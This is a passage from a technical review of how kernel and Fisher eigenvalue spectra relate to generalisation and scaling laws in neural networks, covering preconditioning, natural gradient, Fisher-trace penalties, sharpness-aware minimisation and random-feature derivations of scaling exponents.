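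But a target of zero leaves out the cost of a flatter spectrum. The exact test-error formula shows this cost in the earlier example with five training examples, four eigenvalues of 9 and fourteen of 1/9. If all 18 eigenvalues are made equal, each mode has a learnability of 5/18, and the results change as follows:

| | Original eigenvalues | Equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting factor | 3.09 | 1.38 |
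| Test error, target in one of the top four modes | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Test error, target in one of the other modes | 2.5 | 0.72 |

The test errors in the table are for labels without noise. Label noise increases the test error by the noise variance times the overfitting factor, so for a target in the top four modes, equal eigenvalues give a lower test error only if the noise variance is above about 0.4.

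### Faster training, same final function

The eigenvalues also set the speed of training, and Geifmann and colleagues show that this speed can change without affecting the final predictions. Their preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the residuals r by an N-by-N matrix S before computing each step. In the lazy regime, the residuals then obey

dr/dt = −KSr,

where K is the NTK. If S is the inverse of K, every component of the error decays at the same rate. For the small NTK with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), 37% of each component remains after one unit of time, instead of 7% of one and 68% of the other.

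Geifman and colleagues trained networks to fit sine waves on a circle. The number of steps needed to fit a wave grew roughly as the square of its frequency under ordinary training, but stayed nearly constant with preconditioning.

Geifman and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network trained for long enough makes almost the same predictions on new inputs with or without S. This is because every step is still a combination of the training examples' gradients, and in the lazy regime only one such combination fits all the labels.

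They also suggest choosing S so that KS equals K plus a multiple of the identity matrix, which might prevent overfitting as a ridge does. By their theorem, this cannot work if training continues until the network fits its labels. Their experiment with noisy labels changed the kernel itself, including its values between training and test inputs, which preconditioning does not change. Preconditioning can change the predictions only if training stops early or includes a ridge.

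### Natural gradient

Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so training is no longer slow in directions with small eigenvalues. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in linear regression with more parameters than examples, the method's effect on generalisation depends on which Fisher matrix it uses.

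Natural gradient descent with the Fisher matrix of the training sample reaches the same final solution as ordinary gradient descent, because its steps are still combinations of the training gradients. With the population Fisher matrix, it reaches a different solution, equivalent to regression with a kernel whose eigenvalues are all equal, and this produces the effects shown in the table above.

Amari and colleagues calculated these effects exactly in the limit where the number of parameters P and the number of examples N grow in proportion. Among a broad class of preconditioners, the population Fisher matrix minimises the error due to label noise. For noise of variance σ², that minimum error is σ²/(P/N − 1). With 18 parameters and five examples, this is 0.38σ², the same excess as in the table. Any part of the target that the model cannot represent acts much like extra noise, so it also favours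 natural gradient.

The rest of the error depends on the target. Ordinary gradient descent is best when the target's power in each mode is proportional to the eigenvalue, and natural gradient is best when the power is the same in every mode. The better method switches between these two cases, and the best preconditioner for a given target depends on coefficients that are usually unknown.

To see whether networks follow the same pattern, Amari and colleagues trained two-layer networks to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For natural gradient descent, they estimated the population Fisher matrix from up to 100,000 unlabelled images. As they added label noise, test error rose faster with ordinary gradient descent than with natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent also did better when the teacher was too complex for the trained network to imitate.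 With fewer unlabelled images, its results moved closer to those of ordinary gradient descent, as the theory predicts. At some noise levels, a mixture of the two methods did better than either alone.

### Removing the largest eigenvalues

Subtracting each output's average over the inputs removes the outliers from the spectrum of a wide random network. In *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) trained ReLU networks of many widths on 1,000 Gaussian inputs, with and without this subtraction, at many learning rates. Without it, wider networks needed smaller learning rates to avoid diverging. The subtraction allowed larger learning rates, and the largest rate that avoided divergence no longer depended on width.

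Standard normalisation methods shrink the outlier eigenvalues only in some cases. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over the examples and divides by its standard deviation. Karakida and colleagues proved that it shrinks the outliers when applied to the last layer. The subtraction causes the shrinkage, and the division changes only a constant factor. When batch normalisation is applied only to the middle layers of a ReLU network, the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to the width M. It also grows this way under layer normalisation, which averages over the units in a layer for each example separately. Even in the last layer, batch normalisation's mean subtraction stops this growth only if the number of examples also grows with M.

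These experiments measured only training loss, so they do not show whether generalisation improved. The theory of fixed kernels suggests little direct gain, because a mode's learnability cannot exceed 1, however large its eigenvalue. Reducing an eigenvalue from 10,000 times the threshold κ to 100 times κ lowers the learnability only from 0.9999 to 0.99. An outlier can therefore limit the learning rate while having almost no effect on test error. Removing it could still help indirectly if the larger learning rate led the network to a better solution.

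### Penalising the Fisher trace

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) report the most detailed intervention on trained networks in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. They trained a wide residual network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at two learning rates. At the smaller rate, 0.001, the trace of the Fisher matrix rose sharply early in training and the network overfitted badly. At the larger rate, 0.0316, neither happened. They also trained networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at various learning rates, and those with a lower trace in the first two to seven epochs ended with higher test accuracy.

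Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether the trace was responsible by adding a penalty on it to the loss. For each image in a batch, they drew a label from the network's own predictions and computed the gradient of the loss for that label. The penalty is proportional to the squared length of the average gradient. This differs from the trace, which is the average of the squared lengths, but the two rose and fell together for most of training. In one network, a version that estimated the trace directly gave almost the same test accuracy (79.7% against 80.0%). Neither version uses the true labels.

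They applied the penalty to networks trained with a learning rate 10 to 30 times below the best one. They also tried penalties on three other gradients: the gradient with respect to the input, the ordinary training gradient, and the gradient for labels drawn uniformly at random. The results for VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100 were:

| Training | Peak Fisher trace | Final training accuracy | Test accuracy |
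|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 148 | 99.98% | 36.9% |
| Small rate, input-gradient penalty | 103 | 99.9% | 45.3% |
| Small rate, Fisher penalty | 65 | 97.7% | 49.9% |
| Small rate, random-label penalty | 63 | 86.3% | 48.3% |
| Small rate, training-gradient penalty | 59 | 99.6% | 47.4% |
| Best learning rate, no penalty | 51 | 99.98% | 45.9% |

The Fisher penalty more than recovered the accuracy lost to the small learning rate, here and in the four other settings. It raised test accuracy from 52.6% to 56.7% on TinyImageNet, and from 71.3% to 79.7% for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With the best learning rate and data augmentation, the penalty still raised accuracy in four of five settings, by 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points. It also removed the disadvantage of a large batch size in the small convolutional network.

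When Jastrzębski and colleagues switched the penalty on later in training, final accuracy was significantly worse and remained below that reached with the best learning rate, although a short delay at the start seemed to help.

### What else the penalty changes

These experiments show that adding the penalty early can improve generalisation. It is less clear that lowering the trace causes the improvement. In the table, the largest fall in the trace comes with a large gain in accuracy, but among the last four rows, a lower peak trace goes with lower test accuracy. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, the best learning rate without a penalty gave a peak trace of 26 and an accuracy of 54.0%, while the Fisher penalty gave a peak trace of 57 and an accuracy of 57.1%.

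The penalty can also stop a network from fully fitting its training data. On TinyImageNet, it lowered the final training accuracy from 99.96% to 81%. Reduced fitting cannot be the whole explanation, because the wide residual network on CIFAR-100 still fitted more than 99.9% of its training images.

Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that the penalty mainly slows the memorisation of wrong labels. Early in training, a network's predictions are close to random, so labels sampled from them resemble randomly assigned ones. Penalising the gradients for such labels should therefore slow learning most on mislabelled examples. When 25% of the CIFAR-100 training images had random labels, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. Computing the penalty with uniformly random labels instead gave 58.5%. This explanation involves the lengths of the gradients but not the individual eigenvalues.

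The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so penalising it does not control which eigenvalues shrink or how the eigenvectors rotate. In a classifier, the trace can fall because the network has become more confident or because its outputs have become less sensitive to the weights. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (2026) mentions that Jia and Su proposed penalising the determinant of the Fisher matrix instead. The determinant gives more influence to the small eigenvalues, but it is zero for an overparameterised network unless the matrix is adjusted.

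Jastrzębski and colleagues also tested how long the early effect lasts. They trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with settings that kept the trace low and one with settings that let it rise. They then trained several copies of each with the settings that let the trace rise. The copies of the low-trace network tended to end at flatter minima, as measured by the trace of the Hessian. However, the two starting networks differed in all their weights, so the low early trace may not have caused the flatter minima.

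### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, acts on the curvature of the loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes the spectrum. Under ordinary gradient descent, the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, called the edge of stability. In *SAM operates far from home* (2023), SAM kept this eigenvalue below that level, and increasing the size of SAM's uphill step lowered it further. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* (2023) reports that networks trained with SAM on MNIST reached flatter minima at a similar loss, with the largest eigenvalue closer to the next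 largest ones.

Lowering the largest eigenvalue does not always improve test accuracy. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022), raising the learning rate lowered the largest eigenvalue for both small and large batches, but test accuracy rose with small batches and eventually fell with large ones. In networks without batch normalisation, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improved accuracy only with small batches. Unlike the Fisher penalty, SAM generally worked better when used late in training or throughout than when used only early.

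*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that a flat minimum does not guarantee good generalisation, even in some convex problems. In these examples, a sharpness-aware method converges to a flat minimum but generalises worse than ordinary gradient descent. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can also converge to a sharp minimum that generalises poorly. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness should be interpreted relative to the complexity of the learned function, since some tasks may need a sharper solution.

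### Changing the kernel's alignment

Two experiments from 2026 act on directions as well as eigenvalues. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) begins with networks trained under weight decay, which stops them from fitting their labels exactly. For a network with one hidden layer, no biases and a fixed kernel, the fraction of the target left unlearned along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is 2w/(λ + 2w), where w is the suitably scaled weight decay. If 2w = 1, this fraction is 10% for an eigenvalue of 9 and 90% for an eigenvalue of 1/9.

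If a network can learn features, these remaining errors keep changing its kernel after it has classified all its training examples correctly. Pracher and colleagues assume that correcting the output along a useful direction also strengthens the kernel in that direction. Their theory then predicts that a network will generalise earlier if its kernel is stronger along the useful directions early on.

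One experiment used 40 pairs of networks learning addition modulo 97. The networks in each pair started with the same weights and had the same training examples. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 updates, one network in each pair was also penalised for differences between its kernel and that of a trained teacher network. Both kernels were averaged over examples with the same label and normalised, so the penalty did not depend on their overall scale. The penalised networks reached 50% accuracy on held-out examples after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

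The shared starting point and identical later training make this stronger evidence than a correlation between alignment and grokking. But matching the teacher's kernel changes both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of the student's kernel, and Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that it may alter other parts of training. The comparison networks had no penalty. Penalising them towards a scrambled version of the teacher's kernel would show whether the useful directions mattered or whether any early disturbance of the kernel would have helped.

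In the other experiment, reported in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of trained networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with added noise that the networks could learn only by memorising. Projecting the trained weights onto the top Fisher eigenvectors separated general performance on the task from memorisation of the noisy examples. They found the same effect in small transformers and derived it exactly for a linear model. These results suggest that the Fisher eigenvectors help locate memorised noise in the weights, but they do not show that a different spectrum would have prevented the memorisation.

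### The causal claims that survive

For a fixed kernel, the eigenvalues affect test error, and whether a flatter spectrum helps depends on the target function and the noise. In wide networks, the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, and removing it allows higher learning rates. Penalising the Fisher trace early in training improved test accuracy in several image classifiers, but experiments have not isolated the lower trace as the cause.

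None of these experiments changed the eigenvalues of a feature-learning network while keeping its eigenvectors fixed. Researchers might come closer to this by adapting Geifman and colleagues' method of replacing eigenvalues. They could take the kernel of a trained network, replace its eigenvalues with those of the initial kernel in the same order, and fit it to fresh examples. They could then test a kernel with the initial eigenvectors and the trained eigenvalues. If only the kernel with the trained eigenvectors predicted as well as the trained network, the benefit of training would come mainly from the change in eigenvectors.

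## Power-law spectra and scaling laws

When developers enlarge a neural network or its training set, the test loss usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. In the form that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for language models in 2022, the loss is approximately

L₀ + A/P^p + B/N^q,

where P is the number of parameters, N is the number of training examples, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If p = 0.3, ten times as many parameters halve the second term. Developers fit such curves to small training runs and use them to plan large ones.

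Several theories derive the exponents of scaling laws from a kernel's spectrum. If the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, and a larger model or data set allows eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues to be learned, then the remaining error also falls as a power of model or data set size.

### Deriving a scaling law from random features

The simplest derivation uses a random-feature model, which has P hidden units with fixed random weights and trains only the output weights. Its Jacobian on N training examples is an N × P matrix, so its NTK has at most K = min(N, P) non-zero eigenvalues. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues argued in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) that a limited number of parameters cuts off the tail of the spectrum much as a limited number of examples does. Maloney, Roberts and Sully found in simulations for *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) that K determined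 how far the power-law part of the spectrum extended.

Suppose that with unlimited features the eigenvalues are i^(−a) and the target's power in mode i is i^(−b), as in the learning curves for fixed kernels. Without a ridge, the learnabilities now add up to K instead of N, so the threshold κ is proportional to K^(−a) and the model learns roughly the first K modes. The power in the remaining modes is approximately

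K^(−(b−1)) / (b − 1),

and the error falls at the same rate unless the target is very smooth. If b = 1.3 and there are plenty of data, going from 1,000 to 10,000 features halves the error. If there are only 10,000 examples, adding features beyond that number helps little. (Without a ridge, the error also peaks near P = N.)

As with those learning curves, the exponent b − 1 depends on the target and not on a. A common simplification is to assume that the target's weights on all the features are equally large on average. The target's power in each mode is then proportional to the eigenvalue, so b = a and the error exponent is a − 1. The spectrum determines the scaling law only under such an assumption.

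Training time has a different exponent. In the lazy regime, a network trained for time t learns the modes whose eigenvalues exceed about 1/t. These are the first t^(1/a) modes, so the error falls as t^(−(b−1)/a). *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) uses a random-feature model to explain why loss falls at different rates with training time and model size. It predicts that the best way to use extra computation is to increase the number of training steps faster than the number of parameters. In the example, t must grow as P^a to balance the errors from limited training time and limited model size. If a = 1.5, ten times the computation should allow about 2.5 times as many parameters and 4 times as many steps.

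### Noisy training and early stopping

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, extend the theory to noisy training. They study regression on P Gaussian features with eigenvalues proportional to i^(−(1+α)) and a target with equal weights, so a and b are both 1 + α. They train the weights by gradient descent that continually adds random noise, with variance proportional to a temperature T.

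One of the two parts of the test error, the bias, comes from modes that the network has not yet learned. Because the loss is a sum over examples, the mode with eigenvalue λ decays at a rate of about Nλ, and the bias falls approximately as (Nt)^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.5, training ten times as long reduces the bias by 54%. The actual bias falls more slowly because this approximation ignores random differences between training sets.

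The variance comes from the kicks and accumulates over time. For target weights of size 1, it grows at 2T times the current bias, while the bias falls at α/(1 + α) times itself divided by t. The total error is lowest when these rates are equal, which gives a stopping time of

t* = α / (2T(1 + α)).

With α = 0.5 and T = 1, training should stop at t = 1/6. Doubling the temperature halves this time, but changing the number of examples or features does not change it. The error at the best stopping time falls as (N/T)^(−α/(1+α)), so more data compensate for noisier training. Kramp and colleagues found that simulated stopping times followed the formula, but the lowest error matched the prediction only approximately because the simulated systems were small.

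The bias formula also contains a term proportional to P^(−α), but with a minus sign, so at a fixed time the error rises slightly as features are added. This happens because the target uses the same features as the model, so adding features makes the task harder. The term therefore does not describe how larger models improve on a fixed task.

### Does the data's power law survive a random layer?

These derivations assume that the features have a power-law spectrum. Images and text do, but a network transforms them before its last layer. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that the exponent survives one random layer. Their theorem covers Gaussian data with eigenvalues proportional to j^(−α), where α > 1, Gaussian weights, and an activation function that is a polynomial of degree p. For nearly all ranks j up to the number of features, the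 j-th eigenvalue of the feature covariance is then of order

(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α.

The remaining eigenvalues follow the same power law up to a larger logarithmic factor. In the limit of many examples, the covariance has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the conjugate kernel, so the result concerns the part of the NTK that comes from the output weights.

A quadratic activation creates features from pairs of input directions, and the pair (i, k) has an eigenvalue of about (ik)^(−α). The logarithm arises because the number of pairs with a product of at most X grows as X log X. For example, 236 pairs of different positive integers have a product of at most 100, so the eigenvalue 100^(−α) has a rank of about 236 instead of 100. Because there are many more pairs than input directions, the power law can also extend over more features than the data have dimensions.

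The logarithm matters in practice because its effect fades slowly. For Gaussian data with α = 1.31, Paquette and colleagues applied quadratic and cubic activations, fitted a power law to the eigenvalues ranked 11 to 200, and obtained exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. For the activation y³, the spectrum approaches its theoretical form only at ranks of a billion or more. A random ReLU or tanh layer, which the theorem does not cover, lowered the fitted exponent by at most 0.26.

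They also followed CIFAR-10 images through three networks. Every layer had a spectrum close to a power law, but the exponent drifted:

| Spectrum | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 1.35 |
| Layers of a random ResNet-20 | 1.13 to 1.34 |
| Last layer, trained ResNet-20 | 1.40 |
| Last layer, trained convolutional network | 1.46 |
| Last layer, trained fully connected network | 1.53 |

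Small differences in this exponent would change a scaling law substantially. If the target's power were proportional to the eigenvalues, the error exponent would be the fitted exponent minus 1, so ten times as much data would reduce the error by 26% for a fitted exponent of 1.13, 55% for 1.35 and 70% for 1.53. Paquette and colleagues did not measure test error, and they list deriving its scaling laws as an open problem.

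### How feature learning can change the exponent

The random-feature derivation also assumes that the kernel stays fixed. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan relaxed this assumption in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). In their solvable model, feature learning can nearly double the exponent for training time when the target is hard for the initial kernel, but leaves it unchanged for easier targets. A target is hard if dividing its power in each mode by that mode's eigenvalue and summing over all modes gives infinity, which in the power-law example means b ≤ a + 1.

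Karkada and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment with Hermite polynomials, where training time grew as λ^(−1/2) with feature learning instead of as 1/λ. If this held for every mode of a target at once, a network trained for time t would learn t^(2/a) modes instead of t^(1/a), and the exponent would double. But they trained each network on a single polynomial, so the experiment did not test how modes interact.

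Some departures from kernel behaviour do not change the scaling exponent. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) adds a weak interaction to a Gaussian process. The interaction's correction to the training loss shrank faster with N than the loss itself, so the scaling curves with and without the interaction merged for large data sets. The convolutional networks that Vyas and colleagues trained evidently departed from kernel behaviour in a different way, since they had a larger exponent than their infinite-width kernel.

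### Measuring where learning takes place in the spectrum

*Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) looks for the proposed mechanism in transformers. It examines which eigenvalues of the empirical NTK drive learning at each moment, and whether larger models learn from smaller eigenvalues.

Their method starts from one small step of gradient descent. To first order, the step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient with respect to the parameters. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. By the chain rule, the parameter gradient is Jᵀg, so its squared length is gᵀJJᵀg. This number is the product of three factors:

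‖g‖² × trace of JJᵀ × spectral position.

The first factor measures how large the errors are, and the second measures how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters. The spectral position is a weighted average of the NTK's eigenvalues, each divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The weight on each is the share of g's squared length that lies along its eigenvector.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1. The spectral position is 0.6 if g lies along the first eigenvector and 0.1 if it lies along the last. As training removes the errors along the leading eigenvectors, g should turn towards the others and the spectral position should fall.

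Computing this average directly would require the eigenvectors of the NTK, which has 67 million rows for a batch of 32 stories, each with 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and 4,096 possible values per token. But the spectral position also equals the squared length of the parameter gradient divided by the other two factors, and none of these three numbers requires the matrix. The trace is the sum of the squared gradient lengths of all the outputs, which Nikolaou and colleagues estimate with ten random-sign vectors per batch. The estimate of the squared gradient length has an error of about 23% at a single step and about 3% after averaging over 50 steps. They measured only at selected points in training, and these measurements added an estimated 27% to the computation for the stories.

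In practice, they replaced the squared length with the inner product of two parameter gradients, one computed on the current training batch and the other on a held-out batch. This inner product can be negative if learning from one batch harms predictions on the other.

### Larger models have lower spectral positions

Nikolaou and colleagues trained eight language models with the Llama 2 architecture on SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories. These models had between 1.2 million and 134 million parameters. The researchers also trained seven models, with 103,000 to 12.5 million parameters, to predict the next pixel in greyscale CIFAR-5M images.

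In both settings, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, and larger models reached lower values. In small models it levelled off while training continued. Nikolaou and colleagues call the ability to learn from small eigenvalues "spectral reach" and suggest that larger models reach lower losses because they have more spectral reach.

The main plots show training loss, but each model passed through its data only once, so the loss on each batch was computed before the model had trained on it. Test loss followed similar power laws. When Nikolaou and colleagues fixed the total computation and varied the balance between model size and data, spectral position and test loss tended to change together.

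Width might have affected the spectral position by changing how strongly the networks learned features. A control experiment tested this with the maximal-update parameterisation, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that features change by a similar amount at every width. Larger models still had lower spectral positions. The control covered image classifiers with 460,000 to 7.1 million parameters, trained for five passes through CIFAR-5M, and was not repeated on the language models.

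In a second comparison, Nikolaou and colleagues tested the effect of learned features by training only the last layer, on top of frozen layers that were either random or pretrained. The spectral position was lower with the pretrained layers for every model size and both data sets. Because these partly frozen models overfitted late in training, the comparison uses only the highest 10% of the values in each measurement window.

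Feature learning also changed the second factor, the trace of the NTK. With frozen random layers, the trace stayed constant, as it must when the kernel is fixed. When all layers were trainable, it grew and offset roughly one order of magnitude of the fall in spectral position. In their account, this growth helps a network keep learning from weak signals.

### Other reasons for a low spectral position

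A low spectral position can result from an even spectrum as well as from learning from the tail. If an NTK has ten equal eigenvalues, the spectral position is 0.1 whatever the errors are, the same as for the smallest eigenvalue in the example above. A larger model could therefore have a lower value only because its spectrum is more even. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the measure equals a form of kernel alignment multiplied by a factor for how concentrated the spectrum is, but they do not separate the two when they compare models.

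Unpredictable data may also explain why larger models have lower spectral positions. Even a perfect language model can't predict every next word with certainty, so its individual errors never vanish. But if its probabilities are right, the inner product of its parameter gradients on two independent batches averages zero. The spectral position then averages zero too, even though the model has nothing left to learn. Larger models' probabilities are closer to the right ones, which would lower their spectral positions whether or not they use smaller eigenvalues.

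The same argument makes it doubtful that limited capacity causes the plateau in small models. At any minimum of the expected loss, the average gradient is zero, even if the model is too small to predict well. A plateau above zero means the weights have not settled at a minimum, perhaps because the learning rate is too high. On SimpleStories, the learning rate was 0.01 for the smallest model and 0.00015 for the largest.

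One direct check supports the proposed mechanism. Nikolaou and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of a reduced NTK for the model with 3.8 million parameters, using one story, 256 positions and 40 of the possible tokens. After training, the loss gradient had shifted moderately towards eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues. The check does not compare models of different sizes.

Nikolaou and colleagues' decomposition describes a step of gradient descent, whereas they trained the models with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. The three factors are still well defined, but their product no longer gives the actual change in the loss. They also did not deliberately change the spectral position in any experiment, and they say that establishing the mechanism would require interventions such as holding the spectral position fixed or reshaping the spectrum.

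### A random-matrix model of heavy tails

The theories of random features take a power-law spectrum from the data. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney ask what else could produce one in a trained network. They treat training as a compromise between reducing the loss and staying close to the initial distribution of networks, with temperatures that set the balance. This leads to a probability density for a trained feature matrix M, such as the NTK:

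density ∝ (det M)^(−s) × exp(−c × trace of ΣM⁻¹) × initial density.

Σ is a covariance matrix built from the labels or residuals, and s and c depend on the training temperatures.

The model has three sources of heavy tails: correlation in the data, which enters through Σ; a low temperature during training; and structure in the eigenvectors, which acts through eigenvalue repulsion. The eigenvalues of an unstructured random matrix are rarely close together, because their joint density contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair. Structured matrices have fewer of these factors, and a diagonal matrix with independent entries has none.

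Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney summarise the structure in one number, r, by raising every factor to the power r divided by the number of eigenvalues. For a classifier with 1,000 examples and ten classes, their formulas give:

| Structure of the 10,000-row matrix | r |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Eigenvectors that combine a pattern over examples with one over classes | 100 |
| Separate ten-row blocks | 9 |
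| Diagonal | 0 |

The eigenvalues of M⁻¹ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law as r goes to infinity, while the spectrum of M has a power-law tail when r is finite.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney conclude that more structure, meaning a smaller r, gives heavier tails, but this depends on which other parameter is fixed. The density of a large eigenvalue x contains a factor x^(−s) from the determinant and approximately x^r from repulsion by the other eigenvalues, so the tail falls as x^(−(s−r)). Reducing r therefore makes the tail lighter if s is fixed. Their conclusion holds if the shape parameter γ = (r/2)/(s − r/2 − 1) is fixed instead, so that s changes with r. For example, with γ fixed at 0.5, lowering r from 2 to 1 lowers s from 4 to 2.5, and the tail changes from x^(−2) to the heavier x^(−1.5). With s fixed at 4, the same change in r gives a lighter tail of x^(−3).

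### The model's assumptions and its NTK measurements

The theorems show which spectra follow from the model's assumptions, but not whether trained networks satisfy those assumptions. Real optimisers need not follow the proposed compromise between loss and distance from the initial distribution. The density for the NTK relies on a linear approximation to the network, or on further assumptions about networks that fit their data exactly. The repulsion formula replaces the unknown distribution of eigenvalues with a more convenient one, and nobody has derived r from a particular architecture and training method. The basic theorem sets Σ to the identity matrix, but a label covariance for ten classes has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues.

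Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney measured the NTK spectra of three image classifiers, VGG11, ResNet-9 and ResNet-18, with 4.8 million to 11.1 million parameters. They trained each network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images until it classified all of them correctly, and computed the NTK on the same images. They fitted an inverse gamma law to the spectra, in which the density of eigenvalues λ is proportional to λ^(−k)e^(−h/λ) for constants k and h. This density has a power-law upper tail and falls very quickly towards zero for small eigenvalues.

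Before training, the law fitted the whole spectrum. After training, each spectrum had two humps, and the law still fitted well near zero. The upper tail changed little, so training did not create the heavy tail in these networks. The measurements agree with the predicted shape but do not show which of the three sources produced it. The experiment also did not relate the spectra to test accuracy.

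Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney argue that data cannot be the only source of the power law, because different architectures trained on the same data have different tail exponents. Paquette and colleagues weaken this argument by pointing out that the drift they measured between layers and architectures is no larger than the drift that slow logarithmic corrections can cause in a single random layer. Networks could therefore inherit the same power law from the data and still have different fitted exponents over a few hundred eigenvalues.

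### Can the eigenvalue exponent fix the loss exponent?

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* also derives a scaling law, for ridge regression on features that follow the random-matrix model. The labels are a noise-free linear function of the features with random weights, and the ridge is N^(−ℓ) for some ℓ between 0 and 1. The test error then falls as N to the power

−ℓ(2 + r/(2γ) − r/2).

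With r = 2 and γ = 0.5, the exponent is 1.5 if ℓ = 0.5 and 0.3 if ℓ = 0.1. The spectrum is the same in both cases, so the loss exponent depends on how the ridge shrinks as the dataset grows. For fixed γ and ℓ, heavier tails make the error fall more slowly. This is hard to reconcile with the conjecture, which Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney endorse, that heavier tails go with better generalisation, though they call it "premature" to link generalisation precisely to the model's parameters.

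Wei and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-100 allow a rough test of predicting error from eigenvalues alone. If the target's power were proportional to the eigenvalues, their estimates of eigenvalue decay would give error exponents of 0.48 for the kernel of a randomly initialised ResNet-34 and 0.26 for that of a pretrained one.

| Kernel | Predicted reduction in error from ten times the data | Measured reduction |
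|---|---|---|
| Random ResNet-34 | 67% | 3% |
| Pretrained ResNet-34 | 45% | 25% |

The prediction is too optimistic for both kernels and ranks them in the wrong order, because it does not account for the pretrained kernel's better alignment with the labels. Predicting a scaling law therefore requires the target's coefficients as well as the eigenvalues, even for a fixed kernel. If the network learns features, it also requires knowing how the coefficients and eigenvalues change as the model and data grow.
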